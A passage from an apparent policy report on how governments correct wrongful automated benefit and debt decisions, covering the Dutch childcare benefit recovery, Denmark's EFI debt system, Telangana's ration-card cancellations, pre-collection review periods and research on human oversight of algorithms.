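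By then 69,577 people had applied and UHT had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, or 63%. About 14,740 of these had failed the first test and were recognised only in the full assessment, where staff had more time and information. Roughly four in ten people who failed the first test and went on to a full assessment were recognised. Another 5,286 gave up after failing the first test. If they had succeeded at the same rate, UHT would have found over 2,000 more victims, although people with weak claims were probably more likely to give up.

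### How long parents waited

By April 2021, 31,325 parents had applied and UHT had completed 1,607 full assessments. It completed its 31,325th in late 2023. If it had handled applications strictly in order, some of those parents would have waited about two and a half years. It had finished nearly all the assessments by the end of 2025.

The law lets parents claim a penalty payment when a decision is late. Palmen reports that UHT had ruled on 50,524 of these claims and paid out more than €59 million. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. The Ministry of Finance accepted that the system could not handle so many parents on time and so had not complied with the law.

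Dutch creditors had to pause collection for one year during the recovery operation. Many parents waited longer than that, and the pause did not bind creditors abroad, although the Belgian government agreed to cooperate. Cancelling debts gave more lasting protection. By the end of 2025, public bodies had written off about €1.06 billion that parents and their partners owed from before 2021, and the government had paid €215.8 million of their overdue private debts. The government did not take over informal loans, because staff often couldn't separate the overdue part from the rest. A parent who had borrowed from her sister to buy food had to seek that money through the compensation process instead.

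The last stage has been the slowest. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied for further damages, and the ministry expected about 26,000. It estimated that the original route, through an expert committee, would take at least another ten to twenty years. The government therefore directed parents to SGH, a foundation that listens to each parent's story, and MijnHerstel, an online service. Both let parents settle for standard amounts.

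SGH had budgeted for 14,000 settlements in 2025 but completed just over 1,300. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), it was finishing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and needed to finish at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that the government is expected to miss that target. MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, a third of the time SGH takes, but four in five parents choose SGH. About a thousand parents had signed up with SGH and heard nothing about a next step.

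The recovery operation has a budget of €11.3 billion, according to Eerste Kamer (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch senate. The recognised parents had received about €40,400 each on average after the full assessment, or roughly €1.8 billion in total. Much of the remaining budget is for further damages, debts, support from local councils, payments to children and former partners, and administration.

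### Missing letters and old wounds

A benefits office can lose track of what it did ten years earlier. One office had stopped some parents' payments because they had supposedly not answered its letters. UHT could treat a lack of proof that the office had sent those letters as a sign that it had stopped the benefit without assessing the case.

This rule may have been too generous. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that UHT had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, according to seven people closely involved in the assessments. NRC also reported that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings and that real victims waited longer as a result, according to the summary in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If NRC's figure is right, nearly half of the recognised parents should not have qualified,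 and together they received at least €600 million.

The minister, Sandra Palmen, called the report incorrect and incomplete. She pointed out that the postal records that have since become available show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. To find out who had qualified, UHT would have to repeat every full assessment, including the interviews. She refused to do this because it would frighten parents who had been promised they could keep the money and would delay the rest of the work. Her reasons are sound, but without new assessments the 63% recognition rate remains uncertain.

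Some errors also went against parents. UHT had received 19,903 objections by the end of 2025 and dealt with 11,200 of them. When it issued a decision, the person who objected won at least partly in 37% of cases. Nearly half of the objections ended without a decision, often because the two sides had settled.

Paperwork slowed the process. Parents could at first request a file containing almost every document about all their benefits. Compiling one took so long that most requests never left the queue, and in 2025 UHT replaced these files with shorter ones. Staff still had to black out other people's details, which they did in 13,547 files that year. UHT also hired an outside company to process objections, but this saved no time because of computer problems and difficulties handing over cases.

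Parents whose further damage exceeds the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but they must then show that the problems with their benefits plausibly caused the loss and how large it was. A father who lost his shop in 2014, for example, would need accounts from a business that no longer exists, and would have to separate the effect of the debt from the effect of a bad year's trading.

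Going to court can be just as slow. One family from Nijverdal had to repay tens of thousands of euros after the government wrongly labelled them fraudsters. A court ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully, but an independent examination did not conclude until September 2026 that the affair had caused the parents' and children's psychological problems. Their lawyer believes this is the first time anyone has established such a link in a civil case, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026).

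Money cannot make up for some losses. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* reports that courts have placed more than 3,500 children of affected parents in care since 2005, and that an estimated 5% have gone home. Two sisters returned to their parents after more than ten years with a foster family, where they had built a life. Families had expected a state commission to re-examine each removal, but for now it is giving only a general judgement. Without individual reviews, nobody can say how many removals the benefit debts caused.

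### Denmark's debts that nobody can pay

Denmark's tax authority launched EFI in 2013 to collect debts for many public bodies, including unpaid taxes, fines and daycare bills. EFI was supposed to choose automatically how to collect, for example by ordering an employer to withhold wages or by keeping a tax refund. But it depended on often incorrect data from hundreds of public creditors.

Dates were a particular problem because many Danish public debts expire after three years unless the creditor takes certain steps. Suppose a father's daycare bill fell due in March 2010 and expired in March 2013 because nobody took those steps. If the council had entered the date it passed on the bill, January 2012, instead of the due date, EFI would treat the debt as valid until January 2015 and could take his wages for a debt he no longer legally owed.

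In September 2015 the government shut EFI down after a review by its outside lawyers found that the system had collected debts unlawfully. Staff could still accept payments and pursue some debts by hand, but first they had to check that each debt was valid, and they could do so for only a small share of the millions of claims on the books. Parliament restarted the expiry period for debts under collection so they would not lapse during the delay. This protected public money, but people with doubtful debts had to wait longer for those debts to expire.

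When EFI closed, people and companies together owed public bodies about 80 billion kroner. By June 2025, about 500,000 citizens alone owed roughly 108 billion, according to the Danish debt agency, Gældsstyrelsen (2026). Some of the growth comes from interest and new unpaid bills, so the increase does not measure what the shutdown cost.

The replacement system, PSRM, checks claims as they arrive and can send faulty ones back to the creditor, but it cannot supply a date that the creditor never recorded. Once old debts are fit for collection, staff move them into PSRM from DMI, a database left over from the EFI period. In an answer to parliament published by Folketinget, a minister credited this approach with allowing the agency to withhold wages from a growing number of people. Gældsstyrelsen notes that some debts were still in DMI in 2025 and that citizens could not see those online until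 June of that year.

Folketingets Ombudsmand, the parliamentary ombudsman, has investigated debts that fail the checks. Its *Gældsstyrelsens vejledning om muligheder for at afhjælpe udfordringer forbundet med uafklaret gæld* (2025) explains that the agency cannot collect this "unresolved debt" because of data errors or doubts about its legal validity, and that the debtor cannot pay it off either. Someone who wants to clear an old bill before applying for a mortgage could have the money and still be unable to settle it.

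People can apply to have debts forgiven, but the agency must handle each application individually. According to Folketingets Ombudsmand, it closed 3,442 of these cases in 2025, after an average of 177 days. That was 65 days faster than the year before. At 3,442 cases a year, the agency would need about 145 years to consider all 500,000 debtors, though most will never apply or qualify.

Rigsrevisionen, the state audit office, recently criticized a different weakness in PSRM, the continuing gaps in its IT security. That finding does not show how many of the debts in the system are correct.

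### Checking ration cards in Telangana

A ration card lets a poor Indian household buy subsidised grain. The state of Telangana used a system called Samagra Vedika to look for cardholders who were too well off to qualify. The system combined records from many government departments by matching entries that appeared to belong to the same person. Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards without notifying the families, according to a January 2024 investigation for Al Jazeera by the journalists Tapasya and Kumar Sambhav and the researcher Divij Joshi.

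Matching people by name can easily go wrong. In one case the system linked Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car owned by Syed Hyder Ali, and the rickshaw puller's family lost their subsidised food. A visit from an official could have shown that the family had no car.

The activist S.Q. Masood challenged the cancellations, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. The state received 491,899 applications for rechecking. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and found 15,471 households (7.5%) eligible.

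The true error rate is probably higher than this. The investigation found that families had to prove they were entitled to the food, and that officials often favoured the algorithm's decision even when a family had proof. An official who starts from the disputed record provides little independent review. The applications also covered only about a quarter of the cancelled cards. Some of the other families may have moved away, got a new card or never heard about the recheck.

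If the same share of all 491,899 applicants were eligible, the total would be about 37,000 households. Many would have gone years without the grain. National law entitles most cardholders to 5 kilograms per person a month, so a family of four that lost its card in 2016 and got it back six years later would have missed about 1,440 kilograms, which the restored card would not replace.

### Why re-examination takes so long

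| | Netherlands | Denmark | Telangana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions reversed | 63% of applicants recognised as victims | No overall rate, because staff did not redo every case | 7.5% of applications checked by July 2022 |
| Time from harm to correction | Often more than ten years | Some debts still unresolved ten years after the shutdown | Up to about eight years before the court's order |
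| Cost | €11.3 billion budgeted | No total; citizens owed about 108 billion kroner in mid-2025 | No total |

The 63% and 7.5% figures are not comparable. The Dutch figure covers people who came forward, and UHT sometimes resolved missing evidence in their favour, whereas Telangana's officials tended to do the opposite. The difference may therefore be partly due to who had to prove their case.

How quickly staff can redo a decision also depends on what they have to decide. Michigan's reviewers only had to decide whether each fraud finding should stand, but Dutch caseworkers had to reconstruct several years of a family's dealings with the office and then put a value on the harm. The work gets harder every year because people throw away payslips, couples separate and employers close.

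### Paying everyone instead

A government can avoid much of this work by treating everyone in a group the same way. Australia could refund all Robodebt bills based on income averaging because the method itself was faulty. People didn't have to prove what they had earned in a particular fortnight years earlier, and those who had never complained got their money back too.

The Dutch €30,000 was partly a group payment, and the results strengthen the case for one. After the full assessment, 26,532 of the recognised parents were awarded no more than €30,000. Even if this number includes everyone who failed the first test and was recognised later, at least 8,400 parents passed the first test, went through the full assessment and got no extra money. They did get an explanation and an apology, which many valued, but caseworkers could have used the time spent on these assessments to help families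 who had lost their homes.

The quick test alone would also have missed the 14,740 victims whom caseworkers found later. A government could avoid missing victims by paying everyone whose benefit it had stopped or reclaimed, but it would then pay more people who had lost nothing unfairly. Some Dutch parents may already have received far more than they lost. A parent who lost €500 would get sixty times that amount, which is hard to explain to taxpayers or to a neighbour who repaid a debt they really owed.

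A flat payment can also be much too small. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to three children of a recognised parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the government in their parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The children had already received flat payments of €8,000, €6,000 and €8,000, and their mother €197,092, according to *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard. The court regarded the children's payments as a helping hand, not compensation for their actual losses. It also called the case exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

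Cancelling all of Denmark's unresolved debts would free people from bills they cannot settle and let staff concentrate on debts they can collect. It would also reward some people who knew they owed the money and never paid, while others paid on time. That objection is weaker for small, old debts, where checking may cost more than the state could recover.

A group remedy is hardest to justify in Telangana. If the true share of eligible households is close to 7.5%, restoring every card would give subsidised food to about twelve ineligible households for each eligible one. But the state could have restored the cards temporarily and then visited the families. Some grain would have gone to ineligible households, but eligible ones would have had subsidised food while they waited for an official.

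A group remedy is easiest to justify when the same mistake affected everyone, as with Robodebt. When people's losses vary, the government can first make a modest payment to everyone, then assign caseworkers only to those who lost much more. The Dutch government roughly followed this order, but it put most parents through the full assessment before it dealt with the largest losses. The family in Nijverdal was still fighting for compensation for its actual losses in September 2026.

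## How long must collection wait for a review?

Dutch parents and Indian ration-card holders waited years because officials reviewed their cases properly only after the government had acted. When officials review cases first, the government waits for its money instead. The review may take ten minutes, but it is often part of a much longer wait.

### Where the time goes

The wait has up to four parts: the notice period for the person to reply, the time the case spends in a queue, the official's review, and any pause while the person disputes the result. Suppose a debtor has 30 days to reply, the file then waits 45 days for an official, and the official checks it in ten minutes. If the debtor then appeals, and the hearing and decision take another 60 days, collection has waited 135 days in total. An agency can shorten the wait by overlapping these parts. For example, if an official checks the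 employer's records during the 30-day notice period, the check adds no delay.

The queue is the hardest part to control, because a backlog grows without limit when cases arrive faster than staff can close them. If 1,000 cases arrive each week and staff close 900, the backlog grows by 100 a week. After a year, 5,200 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait nearly six weeks to reach an official. After five years, the wait will be 29 weeks. Hiring enough staff to close 1,100 cases a week would stop the growth, but clearing the first year's backlog would take another year.

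Staff also need some spare time, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one official and random arrivals, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the handling time, where u is the share of the day the official is busy. If checks take ten minutes, the average wait is 90 minutes when the official is busy 90% of the time and 16.5 working hours when the official is busy 99% of the time.

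Actual waits can be far longer. The US Social Security Administration has eight processing centres that handle appeal decisions, debt collection and corrections to records. FEDweek reports that auditors sampled 139 pending actions there and found that 102 had waited at least 300 days, including 60 that had waited at least 500.

An agency's average processing time can fall while its queue grows. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* reported that first-time disability claims waiting for a decision rose from 853,000 in a June 2026 update to 911,000 on 30 September. Yet first decisions took 185 days on average, 24 days fewer than a year earlier. These are applications, not enforcement cases, but the same could happen with disputed debts.

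### What it would take to read every order

Revenue NSW made 1,517,748 orders in 2017–18, and its official approved thousands of bank orders at a time. If each order took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take about 253,000 hours, or 149 staff-years of 1,700 hours.

Several orders can concern one person. The more than 1.6 million orders of 2018–19 were against only about 237,500 people, so reviewing each person once would take much less work:

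| Time per review | Every order, 2017–18 | Each person once, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25,300 hours (15 staff-years) | 4,000 hours (2 staff-years) |
| 10 minutes | 253,000 hours (149 staff-years) | 39,600 hours (23 staff-years) |
| 30 minutes | 758,900 hours (446 staff-years) | 118,800 hours (70 staff-years) |

If a staff-year costs A$120,000, spending ten minutes reviewing every order would have cost about A$18 million. The successful orders of 2018–19 brought in about A$14 million to A$16 million, so the reviews would have cost more than the agency collected. One ten-minute review per person per year would have cost A$2.8 million, or roughly a fifth of the amount collected. But a yearly review could go out of date if the person later lost their job.

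Most of the orders yielded no money, which suggests a way to review them with less staff time. If banks had reported a match and waited before paying, officials could have spent half an hour reviewing each of the 32,000 orders that succeeded in 2018–19. This would have taken about nine staff-years.

### Waiting periods fixed in advance

The US matching Act of 1988 requires an agency to verify a computer match and wait for a reply before it cuts a benefit. Under the current text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, the wait is 30 days unless a statute or regulation sets another reply period for the programme.

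A programme's own response period can be very short. Under the Social Security Administration's *Corrective Actions on Erroneous Awards and Improper Payments in Disability Claims* (2025), staff who find that they awarded a disability benefit by mistake must give the person at least ten days to respond, plus five days for postal delivery. If the person doesn't answer, staff assume the notice was correct and stop the payments.

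Besides the waiver that a Data Integrity Board can grant for some reliable data, the Act lets an agency skip both the verification and the wait if it determines that the notice period might endanger public health or safety.

Compliance checks are mostly internal. Matching agreements last up to 18 months, and the board can extend one for a year if both sides certify they have followed it. An agency must stop supplying records if it has reason to believe the recipient is cutting benefits without the required checks. Each board reviews its agency's matches every year. The agency's inspector general sits on the board but cannot chair it. The head of the GAO may inspect the recipient's records, but the Act does not require regular outside audits.

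The Act sets no deadline for verification. If a file waits in a queue for a year, the person keeps the benefit for that year and the agency bears the cost of the delay, which gives the agency a reason to hire enough staff.

The UK's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 became law on 2 December 2025 and lets the Cabinet Office and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, send banks "direct deduction orders", according to Hogan Lovells' *Banks and EMIs Face Detailed New Information and Account Direct Deduction Obligations*.

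The steps before an order depend on who issues it. The Cabinet Office's Public Sector Fraud Authority must investigate and then send the person a recovery notice that gives the amount and the reasons. It must wait at least 28 days before it takes a claim to court. It can recover the money only if the person agrees it is due or a court rules that it is.

DWP can collect a debt through someone's bank without a court order, under powers that came into use in June 2026, according to New Law Journal's *New debt enforcement powers introduced* (2026). Ministers had already sent warning letters to thousands of people with unpaid debts. While the bill was before the House of Lords, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch warned in its *Report Stage HoL Briefing* (2025) of "serious mistakes" that would put the money of elderly, disabled and poor people at risk. If DWP needed a court order, a court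 would have to look at every debt, whereas the existing right to appeal against an overpayment decision helps only people who appealed at the time.

A person can lose the use of their money before it leaves the account. When the fraud authority orders a bank to pay a lump sum, the bank must keep the account open and stop the balance from falling below that sum, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Someone with £900 who faces an £800 order can spend only £100 while the order is pending. To prevent this, a review must finish before the bank blocks the money. The reviews and appeals listed in UK Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* concern orders already made, although the bill also provided for suspending an order.

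### Half a benefit after about 90 days

When the US Social Security Administration decides that it has overpaid a retired or disabled person, it asks for the money back and then withholds part of their benefit. Sources differ on how long it waits before withholding. According to the agency's public page, *Resolve an overpayment*, it waits at least 30 days. *Change to Title II Overpayment Default Benefit Withholding Rate*, an agency staff instruction of August 2025, sets the first deduction three months after the current processing month, so that everyone has at least 60 days to appeal. KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Retreats From 100% Withholding on Social Security Clawbacks* puts the wait at about 90 days.

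The 30-day and 90-day figures probably describe different deadlines. A reply within 30 days is sure to stop collection, while the smaller payment normally arrives at about 90 days. If the person doesn't reply, the deduction starts automatically and no employee has to approve it.

The agency cut its default withholding rate from 100% of the benefit to 10% in March 2024, restored it to 100% in March 2025, and lowered it to 50% a month later. The 50% rate was still in force in November 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Social Security Can Now Take Half Your Check Due to Overpayment*. The rate for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for elderly and disabled people with very little money, stayed at 10%.

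Collecting slowly can protect people in much the same way as delaying collection. The average retired worker receives $2,094 a month. If the agency wrongly demands $6,000 from her and finds the mistake six months after it starts withholding, it will have taken $1,256 if it withholds 10% of her benefit each month, but the full $6,000 if it withholds 50%.

The notice period is also less useful if the notice is wrong. The SSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, audited overpayment notices in 2026 and found that common errors included wrong amounts, missing explanations and no mention of the right to appeal. SSA also mishandled 63% of the cases it had marked as requests for a written explanation. Someone who spends the first month finding out what the notice means may have no time left to challenge it.

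### When an objection stops collection

If a person appeals a Social Security overpayment or asks for a waiver within 30 days, the Social Security Administration automatically holds off collecting until it decides. The agency also promises SSI recipients, in *Understanding Supplemental Security Income Overpayments* (2025), that their current payments will continue if they appeal within 60 days.

The rule is less generous when the agency wants to end SSI payments that it awarded by mistake. The recipient has 60 days to appeal and ask for payments to continue, but only ten days to ask for them to continue without interruption. A recipient who appeals on day 20 has met the appeal deadline but could still miss a payment.

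The divide between timely and late objections is even sharper in US tax collection. Before the IRS seizes wages or a bank balance, section 6330 of the tax code normally requires it to send a notice giving the taxpayer 30 days to request a hearing with its appeals office. A request within that time stops the seizure until the hearing and any court appeal are over. A taxpayer who misses the deadline can ask for an "equivalent hearing" within a year of the notice. The law does not require the IRS to stop the seizure for this late request, so the taxpayer has to persuade it to hold off. The taxpayer also cannot appeal the result to the Tax Court.

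The IRS can sometimes seize property before holding a hearing, for example when it believes waiting would jeopardize collection or when it takes a state tax refund. It can also keep a federal refund while seizures are on hold for a review. In *Commissioner v. Zuch* (2025), the IRS applied a taxpayer's later refunds to a debt she was disputing in such a review. Once the refunds had covered the debt, the IRS no longer needed to seize anything, and the Supreme Court ruled that the Tax Court could not continue with her case.

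An automatic halt gives people a reason to object just to gain time. Congress reduced that incentive in tax cases by letting interest keep accruing and pausing the ten-year limit on collection during the hearing. A halt that people must request separately is worse because it favors those who know the procedure. Someone who sends in a payslip may reasonably assume that the agency will stop collecting while it reviews the document.

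How long a halt in collection lasts also depends on the review queue. In 2021 the Social Security Administration demanded $95,000 from Amanda Brown, a disabled woman in Virginia. It later reduced the demand to about $60,000 and then $53,000, and repeatedly rejected her appeals and requests for a waiver. In late 2025 a judge found that the agency had underpaid her, according to WTVR's *Social Security demanded $95K from disabled Henrico woman*. A halt until each decision would have protected her benefits temporarily, but each rejection would have ended it, and she would have had to object again.

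### What waiting costs the government

Delay can cost the government a lot of money. When Social Security announced its return to 100% withholding, its actuaries estimated that raising the rate from 10% would bring in about $7 billion more over ten years, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security to Reinstate Overpayment Recovery Rate* (2025). That is about $700 million a year, compared with the $4.4 billion the agency recovered from all overpayments in fiscal 2025. The agency would probably have collected some of the $7 billion after the ten years anyway. But a debtor who repays slowly can die before the debt is paid, and the agency's staff manual has instructions for overpayments whose recovery will continue past 2073.

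Waiting to collect an old debt adds at most interest, but if the agency is still overpaying the person, the debt grows every month. Social Security learned in June 2021 that it had overpaid one disability beneficiary by $9,000 but did not act until May 2023. By then the beneficiary owed about $62,000, according to NewsNation's *Social Security backlog leads to $1 billion in improper payments*.

Officials should therefore usually review benefits that are still being paid before they review old debts. A person loses little by waiting longer for a review of a disputed old debt, as long as the agency isn't collecting it.

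Collecting before a review, however, takes money from some people who do not owe it, which leads to rent arrears and borrowing. Other debts are real, but the agency caused them. The inspector general traced 73,000 overpayments in 2022 to problems with Social Security's calculations, according to CBS News' *Social Security to reduce overpayment clawbacks to 50%, down from 100%*. A review would confirm those debts, so the people affected would need a waiver or gentler repayment terms.

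### A break-even point

A simple formula can help an agency decide whether to review cases before it collects. It needs these numbers:

- *c*, the cost of one review;
- *L*, the revenue lost on a valid debt because of the wait;
- *d*, the share of wrong flags that the review catches;
- *H*, the harm of collecting from someone who owes nothing.

If *p* is the share of cases that are wrong flags, a review prevents harm worth *p* × *d* × *H* per case on average. It costs *c* + (1 − *p*) × *L*, because only valid debts lose revenue. The two are equal when:

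*p* = (*c* + *L*) / (*d* × *H* + *L*)

Reviewing a flag before acting on it is worth the cost if the share of wrong flags is higher than this threshold. The numbers below are invented, except for the cost of a review in the last row.

| Case | *c* | *L* | *d* | *H* | Break-even share of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 debt, money never returned | $10 | $20 | 50% | $1,000 | 5.8% |
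| Same debt, money soon returned | $10 | $20 | 50% | $200 | 25% |
| Same debt as the first row, but officials rarely disagree with the computer | $10 | $20 | 10% | $1,000 | 25% |
| $5,000 debt, thorough review | $352 | $100 | 50% | $5,000 | 17.4% |

Social Security spent an average of $352 to collect a disability overpayment in fiscal 2024, which should be enough to pay for a thorough review. Even at that cost, the break-even point is far below 61%, the share of closed cases in which HMRC had stopped child benefit for an eligible family.

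A poor review raises the break-even point as much as a quick refund does. If officials catch no errors, *d* is zero and the review can never break even, however many flags are wrong. If officials spend ten minutes a case on approvals they don't think about, the agency uses staff time and delays collection but protects no one from errors.

*H* is the hardest number to agree on. In an agency's own accounts, a wrong debt that the person pays without complaint looks like revenue, so *H* may appear zero or even negative. The 1988 Act normally requires a cost-benefit analysis before a matching programme can go ahead, but it does not tell agencies to count money they withhold from eligible people as a cost. An agency that leaves out this cost will almost always conclude that it should collect first.

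Some debts are too small to justify either a review or collection. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up on Cost-benefit Analysis of Processing Low-dollar Overpayments* (2026) estimated that the agency spent $4.6 million trying to recover almost 16,000 small debts worth $2.6 million, or about $290 per debt when the average debt was roughly $160. The real loss may be smaller, because the agency could not say what a notice costs and the auditors had to use the average cost of collecting any overpayment. The agency may drop a debt that would cost more to collect than it is worth, but it has no general rule for identifying such debts.

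### Delay for some people or for everyone

An agency can limit the staff time needed by delaying collection for review in only some cases. If officials spent half an hour each on one in ten of the 237,500 people facing bank orders in NSW, the work would take about 7 staff-years, compared with 70 for reviewing everyone.

Disputed cases are the obvious ones to review because the person has already given a reason to look, but choosing only those leaves out people who never opened the letter. Choosing vulnerable people can reach some of them, if the agency knows who is vulnerable. Choosing the largest debts protects the most money per review, but a debt as small as $300 can equal what the person who owes it spends on food in two weeks. It would be better to rank debts by the share of the person's income that the agency plans to take.

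A delay for everyone also protects people whom no rule would identify, and it needs no extra staff if the agency just waits. At HMRC, paying child benefit for an extra month would have cost only 2% or 3% of the savings.

The best arrangement is probably a short wait for everyone and a longer one for people who object or whose cases look risky. The agency should also have officials review a small random sample of the remaining cases. At half an hour each, reviewing 2% of the people in NSW would take less than one and a half staff-years. Without this sample, an agency doesn't know how many of its unchallenged flags are wrong, and it can't use the break-even formula.

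### Stopping the whole system

The wait for one review is different from the time an agency needs to rebuild a faulty system. Australia's job seeker framework was cancelling about 36 payments a month for persistent failures. Spending two hours reviewing each would have taken about half of one official's time. But the pause on those cancellations will last at least 30 months, because the department had to change its software, procedures and guidance. The length of the pause therefore doesn't show how long human review delays a penalty.

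An agency needs to pause all collection when the fault affects every case, or when it can't tell which cases are affected. Reviewing files one at a time would not help if every official had to apply the same unlawful rule. If the fault affects only some cases and staff can identify them, the agency can pause collection on those and continue with the rest.

The government can still recover money after a long pause in collection. Social Security had stopped using a federal programme that intercepts tax refunds and other payments to people with overdue debts. It resumed in March 2025 and had recovered about $645 million by its update of 2 November 2026, according to Money Talks News. The government probably lost part of what it was owed, though, because some debtors will have died or become harder to trace during the pause.

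## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The break-even formula depends heavily on *d*, the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch. To illustrate how to measure *d*, suppose a system flags 10,000 people for debt collection, 2,000 of them wrongly. Officials review every case before the agency takes any money. They stop 60% of the wrong cases, but also mistakenly stop 5% of the right ones.

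| | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system flags | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Officials stop | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| The agency enforces | 800 | 7,600 | 8,400 |

Without the review, 20% of the enforced cases would be wrong. With it, 800 out of 8,400 are wrong, or 9.5%. The officials spare 1,200 people, but 800 others still lose money they don't owe. The agency also gives up 400 valid debts, worth $400,000 at $1,000 each. The break-even formula left out this cost because it was based on the assumption that officials never stop a valid case.

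These officials override 16% of the flags, but another team could override the same share and leave the error rate unchanged or even raise it. If a second team picked its 16% at random, it would stop 320 wrong cases and 1,280 right ones. Of the 8,400 cases it let through, 1,680 would be wrong, which is 20%, the same share as before the review. A third team that also overrode 16% but was swayed by well-written letters might stop 100 wrong cases and 1,500 right ones, which would raise the error rate to 22.6%.

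A low override rate can also be correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 flags are wrong, officials who never make a mistake will override 1%. We can't judge officials by their override rate without knowing how many flags were wrong. If 2,000 were wrong and officials overrode 100, they caught at most 5% of the errors.

Regulators and researchers still use the override rate to judge human review. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, judges whether human oversight exists only in name by how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. That is a sensible way to look for rubber-stamping, but it cannot show whether the rejections were correct. Michigan's 44%, by contrast, counts only the errors that got through review, and corresponds to the 9.5% in this example.

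### Trusting the machine too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias can lead an official to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as by approving Dana's debt when her final payslip is in the file. It can also lead an official not to act because the system gave no alert, such as by overlooking an underpayment that the system wasn't programmed to find. Researchers have also documented algorithm aversion, in which people reject a computer's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. A reviewer can also accept the advice when it fits a stereotype and question it when it doesn't.

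In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on automation bias and selective acceptance. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, the algorithm was no more persuasive than the expert. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background and had the same result. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the expert or the algorithm.

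The third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, found neither automation bias nor selective acceptance. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but hard to confirm without a similar test from before the scandal. The experiments also used a narrow definition of automation bias. They compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so someone who trusts both too easily would not count as biased.

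The best-known critique of relying on reviewers is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 policy documents that restrict fully automated decisions, stress human discretion or call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that most research contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can correct an algorithm. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from algorithmic advice, but typically to detain people the tool recommended releasing.

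Green also thinks the job of checking an algorithm is close to impossible. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to check the predictions. If an algorithm is so poor that officials must override it often, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. He worries that a promise of human review makes people feel safe about a system that should not be in use.

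Green's argument fits some kinds of decision better than others. Many of the studies he cites concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check when the decision is made, whereas Dana's wages are a past fact that her former employer could confirm by telephone. Enforcement systems are also not always more accurate than people. Michigan withdrew 93% of the first automatic fraud findings it re-examined. Green's remedy does fit Robodebt, though, because the averaging method itself was at fault.

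### A discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist biased advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Germany and Italy for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done arithmetic for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had added up more numbers or returned more money.

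The researchers gave 460 participants no help. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. But even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, and earned no more with the AI's advice than without it.

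The advice still affected who was successful. Participants without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led participants to discriminate against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall pattern as algorithm aversion, but participants absorbed the bias in the advice even though they rejected much of the advice that was good. A regulator who looked only at how often participants disagreed with the AI would have thought they were independent of it.

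The professionals in the experiment were not government staff. They saw the same few facts about each person as the generic AI did, and they could not telephone an applicant or ask for another document. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair for reviewers who have only the system's own data.

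### When officials did better than the computer

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault made the tool display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had more information than the tool because they had heard the caller's account, and they could notice when a score didn't fit it.

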